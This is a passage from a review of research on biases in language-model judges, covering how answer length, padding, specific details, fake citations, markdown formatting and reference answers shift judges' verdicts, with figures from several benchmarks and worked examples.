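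Padding can also shift a judge's probabilities without changing its verdict, which matters if someone uses the probability itself as a score. Among the verdicts that stayed the same, the probability of the padded answer moved by more than 0.10 in 12% of cases when the padded answer was the worse one and in 21% when it was the better one.

The study's results also support the idea that verdicts on close pairs are more vulnerable to bias. Across most of the biases tested, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. In the padding tests, nearly all judges found the better answer easy to pick, so the effect of padding the worse answer may not be as small for closer pairs.

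### Five judges on expanded and shortened answers

Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025 and published the results in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Thakur and colleagues. Each of the 50 expansion pairs contains a short answer and an expanded one, both written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten pairs each cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and an unbiased judge should mostly have declared ties.

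In the 25 truncation pairs, the full answers averaged 485 words and the shortened ones 182. The table gives the expansion scores, which are positive when a judge favours longer answers, from an earlier version of the paper and from the latest one, which also supplies the truncation results:

| Judge | Expansion score, earlier version | Expansion score, latest version | Full answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
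| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | 100% |

The earlier version concluded that all five judges preferred concise answers. In the latest version, three favour longer answers, GPT-4o is close to neutral and only Claude Sonnet 4 leans towards shorter ones. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can reach about 0.28 in either direction, so the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference.

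#### What changed in the measure

The judge saw the two answers labeled A and B. The earlier version subtracted the share of verdicts for B from the share for A, assuming that A was always longer, which was true of only 34 pairs. In the 16 failed expansions, A was shorter, so a verdict for the longer answer was counted as a preference for the shorter one. The latest version checks which answer is longer.

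Let x be the number of verdicts for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter one in the 34 pairs, and let y be the same figure for the 16 pairs. Then:

earlier score = (x − y) / 50

latest score = (x + y) / 50

Suppose a judge splits evenly on the 34 pairs and always chooses the longer answer in the 16. The same verdicts give it an earlier score of −0.32 and a latest score of +0.32.

The two equations also make it possible to work backwards. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores of −0.24 and +0.40 give x = 4 and y = 16. It chose the longer answer in all 16 of the reversed pairs, but in the 34 genuine expansions it chose the longer answer only four times more often than the shorter one. The same calculation for the others gives:

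| Judge | Net verdicts for the longer answer, 34 genuine expansions | Net verdicts for the longer answer, 16 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −22 | +16 |

These numbers are approximate, because they assume the verdicts were the same in both versions, and other results in the paper changed slightly between the two. But most of the apparent preference for length seems to come from the 16 reversed pairs. Those pairs are poor evidence of verbosity bias, because the longer original may have been better than the failed attempt to expand it.

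In the genuine expansions, only Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the shorter one. The latest scores correctly measure whether a judge picks the longer text, but they probably overstate how much all five judges favour length when the added text is filler.

The truncation results are easier to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest score, 88%, or 22 of 25 pairs. No judge favored short answers regardless of what they left out. However, removing three fifths of an answer is a crude change, and a judge could pass this test and still misjudge an answer that lacks one important sentence.

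#### The prompt can change the direction

Soumik also ran the expansion pairs with a prompt that required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at +0.40. GPT-4o's neutrality about length therefore depends on the prompt. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough.

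### Scores for one answer at a time

In all of the padding tests above, a judge chooses between two answers. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, instead studied the scores that two small models run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave to single answers. A very small language model, a version of GPT-2, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people and both judges scored each answer from 0 to 100.

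The correlation between score and length was 0.091 for LLaMA-3-8B and −0.108 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both are weak, with length accounting for only about 1% of the variation in scores. Human scores had a correlation of 0.159 with length, so people gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, while Qwen2.5-7B, if anything, gave them slightly lower ones.

Tiwari then checked whether answer length explained why the judges disagreed with people. The correlation between LLaMA-3-8B's scores and the human scores was only 0.275, and controlling for length changed it to 0.265. For Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 0.340 to 0.364. Both judges made large errors, with LLaMA-3-8B scoring answers 23 points too high on average, but length explained little of the error.

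The study did not pad any answers, so it cannot show how lengthening an answer would change its score. Its answers were also very short. Half had 77 characters or fewer, and the longest had 365, about the length of a short paragraph. The study therefore could not have detected an effect that appears only in answers of several hundred words.

### Differences between models and generations

GPT-4o is the only judge in all three of the larger padding studies, and its results are fairly consistent across them. Padding changed about 2% of its verdicts in CALM and 2 to 4% in the rerun, and had almost no effect in Soumik's test with the basic prompt. Work by Saito and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues shows that GPT-4-class judges favour longer answers when the length brings more material, but the evidence that they reward empty padding is much weaker.

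Other model families have changed over time. Claude-v1 nearly always preferred the repeated list in 2023, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 penalised padding in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24 on the expansion pairs, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the better answer 11 points less often when that answer was padded. The tests differ too much to measure a trend precisely, but one model's result is clearly a poor guide to its successor's. A correction that penalises long answers would help with GPT-3.5 Turbo but would probably make GPT-6.1 Sol's errors worse.

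## How much do specific details, citations and tables change the verdict?

An answer can look thorough without being long, for example by naming a study, giving an exact figure or putting its points under headings. Some judges respond to these features very differently from how they respond to length.

### Long wrong answers and detailed wrong answers

Park and colleagues identified concreteness bias from the errors of six judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models. They kept a suspected bias only if further examples of it consistently made the judges less accurate. Suspected biases that failed this test included preferences for a friendly tone and for answers that repeat words from the question.

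Park and colleagues' set of 80 pairs, EvalBiasBench, has 17 for length bias and 14 for concreteness bias. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, which gives 34 verdicts for length and 28 for concreteness. In the concreteness pairs, neither answer is more than twice as long as the other. This limit reduces the influence of length but may not remove it, because it was based on a single judge and others may be affected by smaller differences.

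The table shows how often seven judges chose the right answer. The last two are reward models.

| Judge | Wrong answer is longer | Wrong answer is more detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.6% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PandaLM | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| FsfairX | 41.2% | 100.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o did well both on pairs where the wrong answer was longer and on pairs where it was more detailed. GPT-3.5 chose the longer wrong answer about four times in five, but it did slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing when the wrong answer was more detailed. FsfairX never chose the more detailed wrong answer, yet it chose the longer wrong answer in most of the length pairs. A judge can therefore have a strong length bias and little or no concreteness bias. Every judge in the study scored higher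 on the concreteness pairs than on the length pairs, but the length pairs may be harder.

The samples are very small. A reward model gives an answer the same score in either order, so the figures for FsfairX come from 14 correct results out of 14 and 7 out of 17. These are compatible with true rates of 77% to 100% and of 18% to 67%. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. GPT-3.5's 17 correct verdicts out of 28 are compatible with guessing. On Park and colleagues' other tests, GPT-3.5 also changed its choice about a third of the time when the answers were swapped, so some of its errors here may be due to their order.

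#### A question about exercise

In one of the concreteness pairs, the question is whether exercise is good for mental health. The right answer is that regular exercise can improve it, followed by a suggestion to try exercising. The wrong answer cites a 2019 study published by "the APA". According to this answer, at least 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week reduces symptoms and can even "cure it", though the answer never names a condition.

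GPT-4o chose the right answer. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and three models trained specifically as judges (PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2) chose the wrong one. Auto-J gave credit for the citation under specificity, under accuracy and again under a heading of its own. Prometheus 2 praised the "clear, quantifiable measure" of how much exercise is needed. Neither explanation contained any doubt about the cure or about whether the study exists.

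Unlike the correct answer, the wrong one has a source, a number and an exaggerated claim. It is also longer, at 27 words to 16. A judge that chose it may have been influenced by any of these differences, or may have missed the exaggeration.

### Made-up citations

CALM comes closer to isolating the effect of citations, because it adds one to an otherwise unchanged answer. Ye and colleagues cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which showed that fabricated citations can make judges less accurate. For their own test, they used 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets covering subjects such as coding, truthfulness and role-play. In their example, the worse answer falsely states that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, and they add a reference to page 143 of a book on comparing decimals.

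The table compares the share of verdicts that stayed the same after this change with the share that stayed the same when nothing had changed.

| Judge | Same verdict with fake citation | Same verdict on a repeat | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |
| Claude-3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
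| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |

With 150 pairs, the differences have a margin of error of about seven points, so the results for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 could be due to chance. The effects on GPT-4o, Qwen2-72B and ChatGPT are too large to be due to chance. The repeat figures come from the full set of 439 pairs, so the subtraction is only approximate.

Padding changed only about 2 in 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts beyond chance, but a fake citation changed about 14. The answers in the citation test were generally closer in quality, so this doesn't prove that citations sway GPT-4o more than length does.

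Invented web addresses affected every judge less than invented quotations or book references did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and the models were trained on many of them. In their case studies, a judge gave the presence of a citation as a reason for its choice, though the citation was fake.

### Details, citations and layout compared

Zhou and colleagues tested these features on many more pairs in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They drew 500 pairs for each bias from a large collection of human preferences. As already described for concreteness, they rewrote each pair to remove the feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one.

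Their examples all concern whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. In the concreteness example, the wrong answer states that 0.110 is "0.20 greater than 0.90", which is precise but false. In the authority bias example, the wrong answer cites volume 4 of an invented work on numeric hierarchy. In the example of beauty bias, their term for a preference for attractive formatting, the wrong answer has a bold heading and a bold result.

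The researchers kept only the pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. This left 362 pairs for concreteness, 380 for authority, 304 for beauty and 291 for length. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. JudgeLM-7B was trained as a judge, and the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 is a reward model.

| Judge | Details | Citations | Formatting | Length |
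|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 66.0% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 30.7% | 28.9% | 35.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 7.9% | 3.6% | 20.4% | 15.5% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

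Details and citations had little effect on the strongest general-purpose models. Added details changed fewer than 2 in 100 of the correct verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, and some of those changes may be random. Formatting and length were still a problem for these models. Formatting changed twice as many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts as length did, and the ratio was reversed for o4-mini.

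Some models trained as judges did far worse. Details overturned 75.1% of Auto-J's correct verdicts and 68.6% of Prometheus 2's. Extra length overturned 51.2% of Prometheus 2's correct verdicts, so a judge can also be more vulnerable to details than to extra words. Zhou and colleagues suspect that current training methods encourage judges to rely on superficial features.

The test only partly controls for length, because the researchers applied the twofold limit before the rewriting. Adding details to one answer and removing them from the other will usually widen the gap in length. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost two thirds of its correct verdicts to length, part of the 45.5% could be a reaction to length. The same flaw would make the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 too high, so it does not weaken the finding that details barely affected them.

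The formatting figures have a similar weakness. In the illustration, the wrong answer gains the words "After careful calculation" as well as bold type, so a judge that switched to it might be responding to that assurance rather than to the formatting.

### A search for unknown biases

Both of these benchmarks test biases that people had already thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, instead had a language model look for new ones. The search starts with seven known biases, including length and authority but not concreteness, and repeats four steps:

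1. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers so that they appeal to one of the known biases.
2. The judge under test compares them with right answers. When it chooses a wrong one, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the preference that seems to lie behind each error and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to the new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

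The test set in the last step is JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly incorrect. The search found 48 biases when the judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One is specificity bias, a preference for specific information even when general information would be more useful. Another, which Lai and colleagues call falsifiability bias, is a preference for detailed and specific answers even if they are false or impossible to verify. This is close to concreteness bias, which was not on the search's starting list.

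That supports the idea that the bias exists but is little evidence of how large it is. Lai and colleagues give no separate error rate for either bias. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to guessing, and its average error rate across all the biases found rose only to 53.1%. The search also accepts a bias after any increase in errors, so some of the 48 biases may be chance findings.

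The error rate of Qwen3-8B, a better judge, rose from 37.1% to 41.3% when the wrong answers appealed to a "numerical bias", and from 36.6% to 40.5% when they appealed to a formatting bias. It rose more, from 36.7% to 46.8%, when they appealed to elaboration bias, a preference for detail that doesn't make an answer more correct. Rewriting the wrong answers to appeal to length bias raised the error rate from 36.7% to 43.5%.

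#### Did the rewritten answers win because they were longer?

Lai and colleagues tried to rule this out by cutting rewritten answers back to about their original length, using another test set with answers rewritten for a mixture of biases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate was 24.9% on the original answers, 46.4% on the rewritten ones and 27.9% on the shortened ones. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%.

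They conclude that length is not the main cause, because errors stayed slightly above the original level after the cut, while errors on answers rewritten only for length and then cut fell slightly below it. But the cut reduced the increase in errors from 21.5 points to 3.0 for the Llama judge and from 20.0 to 1.4 for the Mistral judge. It also removed much of the added material, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that material from the effect of its length.

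A second benchmark from the same paper gives better evidence. JudgeBench-Pro contains 1,178 pairs whose wrong answers appeal to ten of the biases found in the small Qwen model. On average, these answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original test to 74.7% on the new one, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 23.4% to 47.5%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was the most robust of the five models tested, with its error rate rising from 11.9% to 20.4%.

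So an answer can mislead a GPT-4-class judge without being much longer. These error rates do not apply to ordinary grading, because the researchers began with 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept only those that another model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged whichever answer came first. They also do not report how much each of the ten biases contributed.

### The same content with and without formatting

Park and colleagues also considered formatting bias but rejected it. They had noticed that judges preferred a bulleted list of general advice about food waste to a plain paragraph that answered the question, which was about food delivery. But most judges were no less accurate on further examples of this kind.

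Soumik tested whether judges favour formatting when both answers have the same content. The judges compared 50 pairs, each with one version in prose and one in markdown, and saw every pair in both orders. The formatting score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

The two people compared the versions in 30 pairs. They saw the versions in random order, with the headings, lists and bold type displayed as a reader would see them.

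| Grader | Formatting score, all 50 questions | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | – | 57% | 43% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while the people chose it 57% of the time. Some verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were ties. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown in 22 of 23 pairs, a stronger preference than its 73% suggests, and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same as the people.

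The human comparison is weak. One of the two people was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. The margin of error on the human figure is about 13 points. Even at the upper end, 70%, people would favor markdown less than the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 do, but almost as much as Llama does, at 73%.

#### Factual questions and creative writing

The preference for markdown depended strongly on the subject. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, which gave it a formatting score of +1.00. The score was +0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.70 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for GPT-4o. On creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Each score comes from only ten questions.

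Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical and factual answers easier to read. If so, some of the judges' preference for them on those subjects is legitimate. The study does not break down the human choices by subject, so it can't show whether people share that preference on factual questions.

Since both versions have the same content, this test also does not show that formatting can make a judge accept a wrong answer. JudgeBiasBench and BiasScope test that more directly and report smaller effects for comparable judges. Formatting overturned 12% to 22% of the strongest general-purpose models' correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench, and raised Qwen3-8B's error rate by about four points in BiasScope. Layout probably often decides between answers a judge considers equal, but only sometimes outweighs a difference in quality. This would also fit Park and colleagues' decision to reject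 formatting bias, since their pairs always had one objectively wrong answer.

#### Tables

None of these experiments isolates tables. Soumik compared markdown as a whole with prose, and names tables among the features the study did not measure separately. Zhou and colleagues also treated attractive formatting as one feature. Both studies' results make it plausible that a table would help an answer, but they don't show how much, and a table may work differently from bold type or a bulleted list.

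Measuring the effect would require comparing a table with the same facts in sentences and in a list.

### When the more informative answer is wrong

The largest effects come from questions about images. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the question asks for the name of a park, and the picture shows a bench there. One answer correctly says the name isn't visible, while the other gives a name and says it is inscribed on the bench. The judge, a model that can process images, chose the second answer. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the image did not show the name.

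GPT-4o marked the more informative answer in each pair of a benchmark, without seeing the image or considering correctness. People had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, typically because the other one made a false claim. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs in which they had chosen the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the others, which is worse than guessing.

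GPT-4o's overall accuracy, 66.5%, hides this because the first group is about twice as large. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs until the two groups were equal in size, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%, slightly above chance. The figure for GPT-4o follows from its two accuracies:

(85.3 + 26.3) / 2 = 55.8%

Length explains only part of this 59-point difference. When the researchers split the pairs by which answer was longer, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 32.9 points. When they equalised the lengths, informativeness still made a difference of 26.0 to 45.5 points across four judges and two benchmarks.

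The judges also made little use of the images. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of the pairs when it was given the image and on 65.5% when it wasn't. LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without the image. A judge that doesn't check an answer against the image has to rely mostly on how convincing the answer sounds.

There are two reasons to treat the size of the effect with caution. First, GPT-4o determined which answers counted as informative, so when it is also the judge, the measure may partly reflect its own preferences. That cannot fully explain the effect, because the difference was also above 50 points for Llama 3.2 90B and above 30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Second, the judging instructions named depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy, which gave the judges some grounds for rewarding informative answers. But the people who labelled the pairs used the same criteria and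 still rejected the more informative answer in about a third of cases.

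## Why does a judge accept a wrong answer that looks thorough?

Researchers have proposed several explanations. A judge may have learned in training that good answers tend to be long and detailed. The answer may mislead the judge, even on a question it could otherwise solve. Or the judge may give credit for covering the right topic when the answer lacks the fact the question asks for. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same verdict, and some have much better evidence than others.

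### Long winners in the training data

Many judges learn from preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Park and colleagues compared answer lengths in the data used to train several such judges and found that, in most of the datasets, the winning answer is longer more often than it is shorter. They attribute this to GPT-4, which wrote most of the winning answers and tends to write at length. A judge trained on such pairs can get many of them right by picking the longer answer, without checking any facts. A judge could learn to favor figures and citations in the same way if GPT-4's answers contain more of them, but Park and colleagues compared only lengths.

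Their test results only partly fit this explanation. When the wrong answer was longer, Prometheus 2, one of the judges trained on such data, chose the right one in 14.7% of its verdicts. Mixtral 8x7B, the general-purpose model it was built on, did so in 35.3%, though with 34 verdicts each the gap could be chance. But Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the same pairs rose from 23.5% to 76.5% after Park and colleagues trained it on 268,000 examples from existing preference datasets. Preference data can evidently also reduce a length bias, presumably depending on which answers were preferred.

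There is better evidence that training data can change the bias once it exists. Park and colleagues built 8,504 pairs in which the losing answer contains an error but is often longer. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on these pairs and some of the training data for FsfairX, an existing reward model, then merged the two models. The merged model chose the right answer in 14 of the 17 length pairs, compared with 7 for FsfairX alone.

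The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to look for errors or to distrust text that reads like GPT-4's, because GPT-4 wrote nearly 90% of the losing answers. Park and colleagues mention both possibilities.

Outsiders can't test this explanation directly on the most widely used judges, because the companies that make them don't publish their preference data. Lukassen and colleagues found that the five 2026 judges they tested penalised padding, whereas training on preference data that favours long answers should make judges reward it. Either the data has changed or other parts of the training now outweigh its effect.

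### How the answer misleads the judge

A judge reads the candidate answer before writing its verdict, and that answer can affect how the judge solves the problem. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ten mathematics questions and answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 trials, and called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them.

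GPT-4 could answer at least some of these questions correctly on its own. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One candidate answer was $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then wrote that they add up to $295. When Zheng and colleagues asked it the same question without showing it any answers, it gave $280. The answer that misled it was a single sentence, so an answer doesn't have to look thorough to mislead a judge.

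Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem itself before grading reduced the false acceptances from 14 to 6. One of the remaining errors shows why the instruction isn't enough. The problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The solution is −15 < x < 5, which contains 19 integers, from −14 to 4. One candidate answer gave 19 without any working. The other derived the range correctly, step by step, but counted 20 integers in it. GPT-4 found 19 when asked the question separately, but when it was grading, its supposedly independent solution repeated the second answer's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and it chose that longer answer.

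A language model generates each word from the text before it. Here that text already contained a full solution, so the model was likely to copy it. The bare answer "19" had no steps to copy. This may give worked solutions an advantage over short answers even when the working is wrong, but Zheng and colleagues did not systematically compare long and short wrong answers.

In a third version of the test, GPT-4 solved each problem in a separate request, and Zheng and colleagues put that solution into the grading prompt as a reference answer. The false acceptances fell to 3. The improvement came from solving the problem before reading the wrong answers, not from outside knowledge, since GPT-4 had written the reference itself.

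The fall from 14 to 3 is too large to be chance, even with only ten questions, but the difference between 6 and 3 could be. An early GPT-4 made these errors on school arithmetic, so the rates don't show how often current judges err. The test does show that a judge can be able to answer a question correctly and still accept a wrong answer to it.

A judge often can't tell that the answer is wrong. *No Free Labels* (2025) compares judges' grades with experts' grades on 1,200 answers, many to questions about business and finance. When the judges had no correct reference answer, they agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. On other questions, a judge has little to go on except how the answer looks, so length and detail could do the most harm there.

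### Credit for the right topic

A wrong answer can also contain true and relevant statements that don't answer the question. One way to produce such answers is to have a strong model answer a slightly different question. In an example from Park and colleagues, the question asks for ten ways to save energy, and the wrong answer lists ten ways to save water and explains each. On 92 test pairs made by a similar method, GPT-3.5 chose the right answer in 28.8% of verdicts, Llama 3 8B in 44.0%, and GPT-4o in 86.4%. The wrong answers were probably also better written than the right ones, so the similar topic can't explain all of these errors.

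Partial credit on open questions is harder to assess, because a grader may have good reasons to give it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that omits the decisive section of the law. Three judges, one each from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, noted the omission but still scored the answer 5.5 to 6, in the tier for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning. Two of the three human examiners also gave it credit, with scores of 7 and 8, while the third gave it 1 because of the omission.

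*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using answers whose contents are known exactly. Each of the 15 science questions has a checklist of ten points, and Zhu assembled each of the 210 short answers from a random selection of its question's points. Zhu replaced about two thirds of the missing points with a different statement on the same subtopic and left the rest out. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether each point was present.

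The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from those answers and rejected 0.1% of the points present. By these rates, 84 of its 85 errors were false acceptances, so it scored answers almost half a point too high on average.

The errors were unevenly spread, with three questions accounting for 46 of them. This is probably because some checklist points are easy to confuse with related material. The errors also clustered within particular answers slightly more than the difficulty of the points would explain. Perhaps an answer that has already earned several points seems to deserve the next one, but Zhu did not test this.

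### Hallucinated labels

A judge sometimes gives credit for something it made up, such as a match that the answer does not contain. A verdict based on made-up evidence is called a hallucinated label.

Zhu gives an example with a question about how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. The answer contains five of the ten points. The table shows half of the checklist, in shortened form:

| Point on the checklist | In the answer? | Judge's verdict |
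|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant circulates in a closed loop | Yes | Present |
| A compressor raises its pressure and temperature | No | Absent |
| An expansion valve lowers its pressure | No | Present |
| Expansion makes it colder than the interior | Yes | Present |
| It absorbs heat and evaporates | No, evaporation is said to release heat | Absent |

The judge gave the answer credit for the expansion valve, which the answer never mentions. The answer does mention that expansion cools the refrigerant. In a refrigerator this happens at the valve, so the judge may have filled in the valve from its own knowledge. It still identified the compressor as missing and rejected the false statement about evaporation, so it was not accepting everything related to the topic.

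This one invented match raised the score from 5 to 6. If the pass mark were 6, an answer that should fail would pass.

Where the answer had a related statement in place of the missing point, the judge may have misread that statement instead of inventing a match. Zhu does not report these cases separately, so it is unclear how many of the 84 false acceptances involved an invented match. The answers also repeat the checklist points word for word, which makes the task easier than ordinary grading, so the error rate could be higher in practice.

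A judge can also cite a difference between two answers that doesn't exist. One of the repeated-list pairs used by Zheng and colleagues is about the central dogma of molecular biology. Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer partly because it "also mentions who coined the term", even though both answers end with the same sentence naming Francis Crick as that person.

#### The mark "hallucinated" in benchmarks

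Some benchmarks use "hallucinated" differently, to mark an answer that states something false or unsupported. That mark describes the candidate answer, whereas a hallucinated label is a mistake by the judge. A judge would be right to mark the invented answer about Alan Whitcombe "hallucinated". If the judge instead accepted that answer on the grounds that it names Michio Sugeno, the verdict would be a hallucinated label. A "hallucinated" mark is also a hallucinated label when the judge gives it to a correct answer because of a contradiction the judge made up.

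### Do the judge's reasons reveal the error?

GPT-4's verdict on the bookshop question contains a visible arithmetic error, since 100, 90 and 90 add up to 280, not 295. In the question about exercise and mental health, PandaLM's only stated reason for choosing the wrong answer was that it provides a specific study and its findings.

Another of Park and colleagues' pairs shows the same error, this time with length. The instruction was to write a quick story about sailors and a boat. Six judges, including GPT-4o, rejected a four-sentence story in favour of a much longer one with a treasure map and a dragon. Prometheus 2 criticised the short story as "much simpler and less detailed", which was a mistake because the task called for a quick story.

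Other explanations sound reasonable until someone checks them. In a logic puzzle from Zheng and colleagues, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas therefore cost more than both. They do, but both candidate answers gave this as false. GPT-4 described both as accurate and preferred one for being slightly clearer. A reader has to solve the puzzle to notice the error, and GPT-4 solved it correctly when asked separately. Similarly, only someone who reads both answers to the end will notice the false remark about Crick.

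In the Thai exam, one judge justified its score by saying the answer contained the good-faith reasoning, but the strictest examiner had written that the answer did not set out the good-faith exception. The judge may have claimed to find reasoning that wasn't there, or it may have read the answer more generously, and we can't tell which from its explanation alone.

Reading a judge's explanations is a useful check but not a sufficient one, because length may influence a verdict without appearing in the explanation. Many factoid prompts, such as Zhu's checklist, also don't request an explanation.

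### How far a reference answer helps

Judges tend to be generous when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings cluster near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most answers seem strong when the judge sees them in isolation.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026) examined the problem in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested the judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. The first step is important because a judge can look equally generous whether it can't produce the correct answer or can but is easily misled.

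A reference answer helps most when only one answer is right. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures this benefit with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Guessing would score 0.5. On 500 pairs, a judge with no supporting material scored 0.645. Giving the judge background information raised the score to 0.852, and giving it a reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference answer's advantage is that a correct answer repeats it, so the judge only has to compare the two.

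The same paper concludes that a reference does harm when it is only one of many acceptable answers. Giving the judge a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as errors in a test on 310 summaries. The evidence is weak, because the increase was within the range of chance under one of the two scoring methods and only just outside it under the other.

#### References for open questions

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found a benefit even where many answers are acceptable. They tested 11 judges on five sets of answer pairs for which people had marked the better answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the people, first with a basic prompt, then with a more detailed prompt, and then with a detailed prompt that included a reference:

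| Judge | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Averaged over the five datasets, the figures for all 11 judges were 72.3%, 73.7% and 79.1%. The last increase, 5.4 points, is the fairest estimate of what the reference adds, because the detailed prompt already asks the judge to consider factual accuracy and wordiness. The paper's figures for the individual judges imply a smaller gain, about 4.2 points.

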